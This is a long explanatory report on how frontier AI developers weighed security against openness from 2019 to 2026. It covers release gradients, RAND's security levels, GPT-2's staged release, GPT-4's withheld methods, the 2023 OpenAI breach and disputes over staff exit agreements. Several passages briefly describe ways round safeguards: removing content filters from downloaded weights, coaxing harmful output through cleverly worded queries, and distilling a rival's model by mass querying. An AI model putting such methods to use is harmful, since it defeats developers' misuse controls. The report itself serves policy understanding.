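# How frontier AI developers have balanced security against openness, 2019 to 2026

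## What an AI developer can open, close and protect

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models of their day. Since 2019 they have had to decide what to publish and which employees and outsiders may see what they keep secret. Most of the public record concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, which released the Llama models; xAI, founded by Elon Musk, which makes Grok; and several Chinese developers, of which DeepSeek is the best known.

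An AI developer can publish one thing and guard another, and the things it guards face different threats. Public debate tends to label whole companies as open or closed, which is too coarse to be of much use.

### Six separate decisions

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Methods are the architectures, algorithms, data recipes and training techniques that someone would need to build a comparable model. A company can release a model's weights without describing its methods, or the reverse.

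Safety findings are what a developer learns about how its models fail and how people might abuse them. Companies often publish these in a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Safety findings and methods overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes the model both better behaved and a better product. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organization RAND, gives it as an example of a technique that, if stolen early, would have improved every later model the thief trained.

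The remaining decisions concern people. A company can let all employees read about every project, or it can practise compartmentalization, which limits each employee to the projects they need. It can let staff travel, speak at conferences and talk freely after they leave, or restrict any of these. It can also admit outside evaluators, such as METR, to examine its models or practices on generous or narrow terms.

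Suppose a lab called Larkfield lets anyone download its weights and publishes all its safety tests, including the ones its model failed. It says nothing publicly about its training data, and inside the company only the dozen people on the data team know the recipe. Researchers can travel freely but need permission to give a talk. An outside evaluator gets two weeks with each new model, but Larkfield must approve the evaluator's report before anyone else reads it. Larkfield is open about weights and safety findings, closed about methods and internal access, and somewhere in between on staff and evaluators. A competitor that kept its weights private, published its training methods and let evaluators publish whatever they liked could call itself open with about as much justification.

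### The gradient of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) is the best-known attempt to replace the labels "open" and "closed" with a scale. It has six levels. When a system is fully closed, nobody outside the developer can use any part of it, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Google announced its image generator Imagen, and DeepMind its language model Gopher, but both companies initially kept their systems fully closed. In a staged release, the developer publishes smaller or more restricted versions first and watches for misuse, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. Hosted access lets people use the model through the developer's own service, and access through an API (a programming interface) lets customers' software send it queries. The developer of a downloadable model releases the weights but may withhold other components, such as the training data. A fully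 open release includes every component. One example is BLOOM, a language model that more than a thousand researchers built in public.

Staged release fits this scale slightly awkwardly because it is a schedule rather than a level of access like the other steps. Solaiman classifies each system by how its developer first released it, so GPT-2 counts as staged even though anyone can now download it.

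Each step towards openness makes a system easier for outsiders to audit and harder for the developer to control. The biggest change comes when a developer goes from offering a model through an API to letting people download it. A company that runs the model on its own computers can log what users do, slow them down or cut them off. Once thousands of people have downloaded the model, the company cannot recall it, and those people can remove the content filters. A plan to release a model in stages can also fail. Stability AI meant to do this with its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

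People who are allowed to download a model may also be unable to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running the largest Llama 3.1 model locally takes at least eight high-end Nvidia processors, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. Using a model through a chat window requires no special hardware or technical skill. For misuse that needs no technical skill, a closed-weight model with a good interface may therefore be accessible to more people than an open-weight model of that size.

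Solaiman's gradient covers the model itself, components that help outsiders analyse its risks, and components that help them replicate it. These three categories roughly match weights, safety findings and methods. The gradient was not meant to describe who inside a company may read which documents, or who may travel.

### What secrecy defends against

Weights are an obvious target because stealing them avoids the cost of training a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a stolen model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. The thief could then use the model without filters or monitoring.

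Model weights are large, which helps the defender. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's take up terabytes. A developer can keep few copies and impose two-party authorization, so that nobody can reach the weights without a second person's approval. It can also add egress control, which limits what data, or how much of it, may leave a protected system. At a limit of one megabyte a second, copying out one terabyte of weights would take eleven and a half days of uninterrupted transfer, giving someone a fair chance of noticing. A two-page note on a training method might come to ten kilobytes, which would take a hundredth of a second to copy at the same rate.

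A researcher at a lab with all of these controls could still resign and take what she knows to a competitor. She never had a copy of the weights, but she remembers that the lab's last big improvement came from changing the order in which it fed data to the model. She also remembers two other ideas that the lab spent months on without success. Securing the weights does not protect this knowledge. The lab's main defence was to limit what she learned while she worked there. After she leaves, it can turn to trade-secret law, which protects valuable information only if the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret.

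Weights give their holder a working model at once, whereas the methods she carries are useless without the computing power, data and engineers to apply them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. But a competitor that has those can use the methods in successive generations of models, which makes them more valuable than the weights in that respect. The researchers cite estimates that each year better algorithms have roughly tripled what a given amount of computing power can achieve.

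Distillation gets around both kinds of protection. It means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Engineers routinely do this with their own models to get smaller ones that cost less to run. A competitor can try it on someone else's model, without a break-in or an informant, by sending a great many queries through the public product and keeping the answers. Several disputes in 2025 and 2026 involve accusations of this. Developers can cap queries per account and look for suspicious patterns, but they cannot withhold answers altogether if they sell them. In 2024, the experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that they did not know how feasible such AI-specific attacks were.

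Misuse by the public is a different problem because users have permission to use the model. Keeping the weights private helps, since the developer can filter content, monitor use and ban users. Even so, users can get harmful output from some hosted models through cleverly worded queries alone. Keeping methods secret does little to prevent misuse of the developer's own product. At most, it makes it harder for others to build a comparable model without safeguards.

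### RAND's five security levels

RAND studied how securely developers should protect model weights. It interviewed 32 experts, catalogued 38 ways of attacking a developer and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the attacker it should be able to stop. The sizes below are rough upper bounds, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in their later study.

| Level | Attacker | Size of the operation |
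|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but real access |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

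A typical SL1 attacker tries leaked passwords on thousands of companies at once. Multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, usually stops this. An SL5 attacker might be an intelligence service that spends years on a single developer, plants an agent among its staff and tampers with hardware before delivery. For SL5, RAND prescribes a network with no outside connection for any weights not in production use, supervised access for everyone, and eight independent layers of security. RAND wrote in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

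Only SL3 and above cover insider threat, the risk of theft, leaks or sabotage by someone with legitimate access. A developer at SL2 may therefore be well defended against outsiders but have little protection against a disgruntled engineer on its own staff.

RAND's levels are a way to measure security, and RAND expressly declined to call them a standard or a compliance regime. A company that says it is at SL3 is therefore giving its own opinion unless it names someone who checked. The experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable. Anthropic's ASL-3, the set of security and deployment safeguards it first activated in May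 2025, belongs to a different scale despite the matching number.

RAND made only small changes when it revised the report in June 2024. A larger development came in March 2026, when an industry group, the SL5 Task Force, issued a first draft of requirements for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft extends protection from weights to research, software and any model outputs that a competitor could use for distillation. It is meant to enable developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, with a warning that being listed does not imply endorsement, so the draft is not evidence that either company has adopted it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* puts current best practice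 at frontier developers below SL5.

### Protecting what people know

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND built a parallel scale for methods. They list 44 lines of attack, most of them carried over from the study of weights. The six new ones include former employees, skilful questioning of current employees, and looking over someone's shoulder at a screen. The experts they consulted rated the risk from former employees as real even when the adversary is an amateur. These findings rest on the judgement of about twenty specialists rather than recorded thefts, but they fit what one would expect of information that a person can pass on in conversation.

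Compartmentalization is the main defence at every level above the lowest. It begins as an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know. By the third level it is a formal system with codewords and separate non-disclosure agreements for each compartment. The fourth level adds strict rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships, and review of what staff publish. At the fifth, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work.

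A developer can protect its weights largely with technical controls while its researchers go on publishing, but protecting its methods against a capable state means restricting what its employees may read, say and visit. A single company can be at different levels on the two scales. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level four and its methods at level two.

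### What secrecy costs

Security slows work down. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommends that no one have standing access to critical systems and that staff ask a colleague for time-limited access. It says security can interfere with productivity but creative design can limit the damage, which is the company's own assurance and comes without figures. The damage is harder to limit at higher security levels. Thiergart and colleagues would cap the data leaving a protected enclave so tightly that training one model across distant data centres might become infeasible. The top security level for methods bars anyone from working in two of the most sensitive compartments, although AI researchers often need to combine results from several areas.

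Recruiting probably suffers as well. Researchers show what they can do by publishing papers, so an employer that forbids publishing or imposes travel rules has to offer them something else in return.

Closing a system also limits outside checking. Only the developer can study a fully closed system, and Solaiman notes that the developer can choose flattering examples to show, such as an image generator's pictures of animals and silhouettes but no human faces. An API allows some independent testing, but outsiders still cannot inspect the training data or see how the developer reached its conclusions about safety.

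### What kind of evidence exists

Companies' own documents are the most plentiful source, but they are better evidence of what a company promised than of what it did. In 2023, for example, Anthropic said it was still putting in place the controls it recommended. Silence is also hard to interpret, because a developer has a legitimate reason not to publish details of its defences.

Court filings can reveal internal messages and sworn statements that no company would have volunteered, but a complaint's claims are one side's allegations until a court rules on them. Much of what outsiders know about internal access and staff restrictions comes from journalists who quote unnamed employees. These employees may be the only people able to know, but they may also have a grievance or have seen only part of the company, and readers have no way to tell. Such a claim becomes much more credible if the company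 confirms it, but a refusal to comment is not evidence either way.

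## 2019–2022: OpenAI begins to withhold models while rivals keep publishing

AI researchers in the 2010s expected one another to publish, and a laboratory that wanted to hire them had to allow it. OpenAI, which began in December 2015 as a non-profit, also made openness part of its purpose. In its mission statement, it promised to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way." The programmer Simon Willison compared successive versions of the statement and found that OpenAI cut those words in 2018.

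### What the founders expected

At least two of OpenAI's founders had never expected it to keep sharing its research openly. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, Elon Musk forwarded to his co-founders a message from someone who considered open-sourcing AI dangerous. One of them, the researcher Ilya Sutskever, replied that the worry was about a sudden leap in AI abilities. If a safe system were harder to build than an unsafe one, he argued, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. As AI came closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He added that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup".

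OpenAI (2024) released this exchange in March 2024 while fighting a lawsuit from Musk, so it had reason to quote selectively. In the main text of its post, OpenAI ended the quotation just before a parenthetical remark in which Sutskever called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". The email is good evidence both that OpenAI's leaders foresaw secrecy on safety grounds three years before they first withheld a major model, and that they valued openness partly because it attracted staff.

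They were open about the idea with some people. In March 2016 a fact-checker at *Wired* magazine asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted an answer saying this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

Jack Clark (2018), who spoke for OpenAI at a congressional hearing in April 2018, told the committee that the organization had recently published its Charter. In the Charter, OpenAI said that it still published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. OpenAI was therefore planning to treat methods and safety findings differently a year before it had a model it thought worth withholding.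 It gave no commercial reason for secrecy in that passage, although by its own later account its leaders had realized in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year.

### GPT-2, step by step

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model, to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue the text for a page or more. One sample, a story about English-speaking unicorns, became well known. A former OpenAI intern wrote in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that the story shocked him. In late 2016, he had searched the output of an earlier dialogue system for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context.

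OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full model's weights, training data and training code. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. OpenAI published a technical paper and a version less than a tenth of the size. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the malicious uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing.

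OpenAI conceded that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2 and said it was not sure its decision was right. It hoped to limit how many organizations might release such a model at first, to give the field time to discuss the consequences. Three of the announcement's seven authors, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic.

In February 2019, OpenAI promised only to discuss its GPT-2 release strategy again in six months. OpenAI revised its position in May, according to MIT Technology Review, and began to describe a "staged release" of larger and larger versions. OpenAI's later accounts obscure this change. In a comment to a US government agency, for example, OpenAI (2024) presented staged release as its answer to the original question of how to deploy GPT-2.

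| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Published a paper and the code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Shared the two larger versions with selected partners; published sample outputs for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | Published a report on the release and a model agreement for sharing unreleased systems |
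| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published the remaining weights and a detector |

OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters; the table uses the figures from OpenAI's later documents. The November date comes from Synced (2019), a technology news site.

Between stages, OpenAI and four universities and institutes studied what people could do with the model. In research from Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's output. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies further trained GPT-2 on texts from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and used it to generate propaganda for each.

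Detection turned out to be hard. OpenAI's detector recognized about 95% of the text from the full GPT-2 model, and OpenAI thought a working system would need an accuracy of at least 99.9%. Suppose a social network receives a million posts a day, a thousand of them from GPT-2, and its detector is right 95% of the time about both human and synthetic posts. The detector will flag 950 of the synthetic posts and 49,950 that people wrote. At 99.9% accuracy, it will wrongly flag 999.

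When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. In a Cornell survey, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version that was already public. Releasing the full model therefore seemed to add little danger.

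This is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's caution in February was justified. Until November the public could misuse only the smaller versions of GPT-2, and OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat. One would expect no misuse if the delay worked, but also if GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

### Was the danger overstated?

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 drew criticism in 2019. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected that it had hinted at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI* called for the model's release and described a flurry of press coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, set out a case for releasing the model because its author felt that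 side of the argument had received little careful thought.

Others pointed out that Photoshop had long made fakes possible. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* answered that fake media was easier to produce than ever before, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media to learn what was true.

The critics' best evidence came from OpenAI itself, which by August had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The chipmaker Nvidia had also trained a similar model more than five times as large. Withholding GPT-2 from organizations like these achieved nothing. But nobody had yet released a model of GPT-2's full size to the public, and two other teams, one at the software company Hugging Face and one at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had also held back their larger models. OpenAI's decision therefore kept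 such a model from the general public for some months, which was its stated aim.

OpenAI defended staged release most fully in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, a report it issued in August 2019 and revised in November. OpenAI argued that the flexibility that makes language models useful also makes them open to misuse, and that releasing them in stages leaves time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grow. MIT Technology Review noted that the company considered both the stages and the research partnerships worth repeating. The argument is a reasonable defence of going slowly, but it does not really answer the EFF, which had complained about how little OpenAI did to support its warnings when it made them.

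The partnerships also let OpenAI choose who could study the unreleased versions, and researchers who depend on a developer for early access may hesitate to publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a later survey of the field, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the researchers instead.

### Secrecy inside the company

In February 2020 the journalist Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* on how OpenAI treated information and people. She had spent three days at its office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators and others. Hao concluded, in a passage quoted at length in the forum thread *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, that OpenAI's public claims did not match how it worked in private. She thought competitiveness and a growing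 need for money had eroded its founding ideals of transparency and collaboration. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) summarized her article as describing a company buckling under its own ambition.

Many of Hao's sources insisted on anonymity, either because OpenAI had not authorized them to speak or because they feared retaliation. OpenAI did not concede her conclusion, but nearly three dozen interviews is a lot for a company of that size. Even if one doubts her conclusion, the sources' fear is some evidence that staff did not feel free to talk.

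Hao's explanation differs from the Charter's. OpenAI had set up a for-profit arm in early 2019, within weeks of withholding GPT-2, and its investors could earn up to a hundred times what they put in. If Hao was right, commercial pressure and concern about misuse were both making the company less open.

### Selling access to GPT-3

Four months later OpenAI gave a commercial reason of its own. In May 2020 it had published a paper on GPT-3, a much more capable successor to GPT-2, but TechTalks reported that it decided to sell access to the model rather than release it. On 11 June it opened an API, which let customers use the model while OpenAI kept the weights.

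OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of open-sourcing its models. First, revenue from the API would pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so expensive to run that few organizations other than large companies could have used a download. Third, an API would give OpenAI control over misuse that it would not have if people could download the models.

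The second reason undercuts the third, because if only large companies could afford to run GPT-3, the spammers and trolls who had worried OpenAI in 2019 could not have run it either. Controlling access was therefore useful mainly against well-funded abusers until computing became cheap enough for others to run the model.

OpenAI set out to use that control. It admitted customers by application and reviewed each product before it went live, asking among other things who would use it and how open-ended it was. A tool that turned a shop's stock list into short product descriptions would have looked fairly safe by these criteria, unlike one that produced unlimited text from any prompt. OpenAI said it would end access for harassment, spam, radicalization and astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

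The best evidence that such control works came later. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that they could not have done so if the hackers had been able to run the models on their own machines. This claim is plausible, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in making it.

The API served both safety and revenue, so the decision to use it doesn't show which mattered more. OpenAI's other releases don't show this either. The company continued to publish the weights of some models, such as CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. But it withheld its flagship language models, which were the most valuable to sell and probably also the most useful to propagandists. In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products, which at least suggests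 that revenue was an important consideration.

In January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology, Fortune (2025) reported. By then he also admitted that DeepSeek had narrowed OpenAI's lead.

### Google, DeepMind and Meta

Google and DeepMind, then separate companies with the same parent, kept publishing papers but seldom released their largest models. In early 2019, researchers were widely adapting language models, including Google's BERT, to new tasks. By 2022, outsiders could learn a good deal about how DeepMind had built Gopher but could not use it. OpenAI had published a paper on GPT-3 and also let outsiders apply to use the model.

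Solaiman tracked releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that Google and DeepMind were the most frequent developers of fully closed systems. OpenAI restricted its systems without closing them completely more often than any other company. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be fairly open, while larger ones tended to be closed, especially those from big companies.

In that record the move towards closure begins with GPT-2, but the timing does not prove that other companies followed OpenAI's example. After 2021 many more large companies could build such models, and a company with a product to protect has its own reason to keep its models private.

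The most open developers were largely groups founded to work openly, such as EleutherAI, a loose collective that released its GPT-Neo and GPT-J models with their training data. Outsiders also found ways to infer some of what companies withheld. EleutherAI, for example, used a testing tool to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API.

Meta was the main exception among the large companies. In May 2022 it released OPT-175B, a language model about as large as GPT-3. Researchers had to apply for the weights of the largest version, so it was not quite an open-weight model. But Meta also published its engineers' logbook of the training run, including the crashes and restarts. Unlike weights, a logbook like that shows other developers which problems to expect when they train their own models.

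### What people believed before ChatGPT

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the field had no agreed rule about releasing models and no body that could make one. Solaiman cites a survey in which about half of natural language processing researchers thought professionals should be ethically responsible for later misuse of what they release. It was unclear whether open projects such as EleutherAI's would push the closed companies to change.

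That dispute was mostly about weights and access. OpenAI was withholding its largest models, in line with its Charter's forecast that it would publish less, but it had hardly cut back on papers. Google had not yet restricted its own researchers' papers. People in the field that November could reasonably expect the next large model to come with a paper explaining how its developer had built it, whether or not anyone outside the company could run it.

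## 2023–2024: OpenAI's silence on GPT-4, the break-in and disputes with staff

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and published a paper with it, as people in the field had expected. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes at length what the model could do. On a simulated bar exam, for example, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of candidates, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. But the report contains almost no information about how OpenAI built the model.

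### What the report left out

OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models. It had trained the model to predict the next piece of text, using public and licensed data, and then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The company declined to give further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, computing power, dataset or training method. With GPT-2, it had withheld the full weights for nine months but published the model's size on the first day.

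OpenAI withheld details even when demonstrating that it could forecast a large model's performance before training had finished. Its researchers trained smaller models, some with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text. They then fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is computing power, L is the loss, a and b set the shape of the curve, and c is the loss that would remain however much computing power one added. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. But the report omits the values of a, b and c, and its graph gives computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see that the forecast worked but not how much computing power GPT-4 took.

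OpenAI was more forthcoming about safety. It published a system card that covered risks such as disinformation, privacy and cybersecurity, and described how outside experts had tried to make the model misbehave. It also released Evals, its software for testing models. The company had forecast roughly this approach in its 2018 Charter.

OpenAI gave two reasons for not disclosing GPT-4's methods, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", and did not rank them. It also said it would share further details with outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. OpenAI would choose these advisers itself, as it had chosen its research partners for GPT-2.

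### Sutskever's defence

In interviews that appeared the next day, Ilya Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, put competition ahead of safety as a reason for the secrecy. He told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, that OpenAI was secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". OpenAI did not want rivals to copy its achievement quickly. He told The Verge's Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change once models could easily do a great deal of harm.

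These remarks are better evidence of motive than most company statements, because Sutskever gave the less flattering reason first. By his own account, the safety argument for hiding GPT-4's methods applied mostly to later models.

Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. "Flat out, we were wrong," Sutskever replied, adding that open-sourcing made no sense for anyone who expected AI to become extremely powerful. This is hard to reconcile with his 2016 email, which suggests that he had seen openness as temporary from the start. He gave a fuller version of the argument in April 2023, which Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023) summarizes. He accepted that open-source AI keeps power from concentrating among its builders, but thought that open-sourcing the powerful models of the future would be irresponsible.

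Ben Schmidt, an executive at the AI company Nomic, told Vincent that people could not tell where GPT-4 would fail without knowing what data it had learned from. He compared it to a self-driving car, which he would not trust in snow if its makers had trained it only in warm places. A developer therefore cannot neatly publish safety findings while hiding methods, because information about the dataset is part of both. Sutskever conceded that outside study of models helps in developing safeguards, and said OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for that purpose. But without a description of the data to guide their search, researchers with access to a model have to find its failures by trial and error.

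Some people suspected a third motive, which was to avoid copyright suits. Companies that had trained image generators on material from the internet were facing such suits, and listing training data makes a claimant's work easier. Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data. His silence doesn't show whether the data included any, but it leaves the legal explanation open.

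Jess Whittlestone, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy. But she objected to individual companies making the decision, and wanted independent third parties to help judge which models were safe to release.

### The break-in

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems. The public did not hear about it until 4 July 2024, when the New York Times published an article that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran, as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The Times, which disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over copyright, relied on two unnamed people who knew about the incident.

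According to these sources, the hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its AI. If so, the hacker got information about methods but no model weights. Executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and informed the board.

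The sources said the executives did not tell the public because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They said the executives also did not treat the theft as a national security matter, because they thought the hacker was a private person and knew of no link to any foreign state. OpenAI did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because if a private individual could get in, a foreign intelligence service probably could too. RAND's later scale places lone attackers with modest means in its two lowest levels. Since OpenAI never called in the FBI, American investigators had no chance to check its belief about who the hacker was.

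OpenAI has confirmed part of this account. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that, according to a spokesperson, the company had informed its board and employees in 2023 and had fixed the underlying problem. The spokesperson did not say what the hacker took.

Reuters reported more specifically, in a November 2026 article carried by NDTV, that the outsider took details about GPT-4. OpenAI answered that the hacker had reached only channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service, that were open to the whole company. These channels may well be the forum in the Times article, so the two reports are compatible. OpenAI's answer implies that restricted channels stayed safe, which limits the damage. But if Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI was letting every employee read details about a model it would tell the public almost nothing about. Neither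 news report lists the stolen details, so it is unclear how many of the gaps in the technical report they would have filled.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Five people told Reuters that employees had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and that some of those employees thought management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. Matt Knight, its head of security in 2024, had told the Times that this investment began years before ChatGPT.

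The best-known of these critics is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, a group that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to three people who spoke to Reuters. He feared that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology.

Aschenbrenner gave his version in June 2024 in a podcast interview, Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* quotes him calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" in the memo to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or key algorithmic secrets. He said he showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, and most of them found it helpful. A few weeks later, after a major security incident at OpenAI, he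 sent it to a couple of board members.

He said that managers were very unhappy he had gone to the board, and that the human resources department gave him a formal warning. He also said the department had called his own warning about the Chinese Communist Party "racist" and "unconstructive", according to Futurism.

OpenAI's chronology conflicts with Aschenbrenner's. A spokesperson told the Times that the company had dealt with the 2023 break-in and told the board about it before he joined. If that is right, he cannot have written his memo a few weeks before the break-in. He may have meant a later incident that nobody has described publicly, or one side may have the order wrong. The Times and Reuters both place his approach to the board after the break-in, which fits either version.

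In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who did not sign a letter calling for Altman's return. He said that before his own dismissal, a lawyer questioned him about his views on AI progress and government involvement, his conduct during those days in November, and whether he and his team were loyal to the company.

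OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The Information, citing one unnamed person, reported that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. In remarks quoted by NDTV, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He told Patel that he had removed anything sensitive and that such sharing was normal at OpenAI. When he asked what was confidential in the document, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything a human brain can) by 2027 or 2028. He thought OpenAI had already made a similar timeline public.

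Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo. The OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She also said OpenAI disagreed with how he described its security.

Aschenbrenner's story is detailed, and OpenAI has not publicly answered most of the details. But he also stood to gain from it. The interview came out with his essay series *Situational Awareness*, in which he argued that American AI companies needed far stronger security, and he was launching an investment firm at the same time. Fortune (2025) later described how he had turned the essays into a hedge fund's investment thesis. An employer also has an obvious reason to deny punishing someone for a warning. The safest conclusion is that OpenAI dismissed him for sharing a document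 outside the company, and that it is still disputed whether it would have done so if he had not gone to the board.

### Exit agreements

Aschenbrenner could speak freely because he had turned down an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticizing OpenAI. Dubach writes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that, by Aschenbrenner's account, turning it down cost him roughly a million dollars.

Few outsiders knew about these agreements until May 2024. That month Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team, left OpenAI. Two other safety researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had left earlier that year (Fortune, 2024). On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox why former OpenAI employees said so little about the company.

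OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticize the company, with no end date. They also had to promise not to reveal that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

An engineer who left OpenAI after three years might have vested equity worth $1.5 million on paper. She would receive a letter giving her 60 days to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, even on the basis of public information, and never to mention the agreement itself. If she refused, she could lose the equity. Employers commonly offer severance pay in return for such a promise, which leaves a worker who declines no poorer than before, but this engineer would be risking money she had already earned.

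Altman responded publicly the next day. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. On 22 May Piper published company papers that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel equity, including incorporation documents that Altman had signed in April 2023. By signing them he formally approved those clauses, though his signature does not prove that he had read them.

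OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It released them from the non-disparagement clause, unless it bound both sides, and said it would drop the clause from its standard exit papers. Former staff still had to keep its trade secrets confidential.

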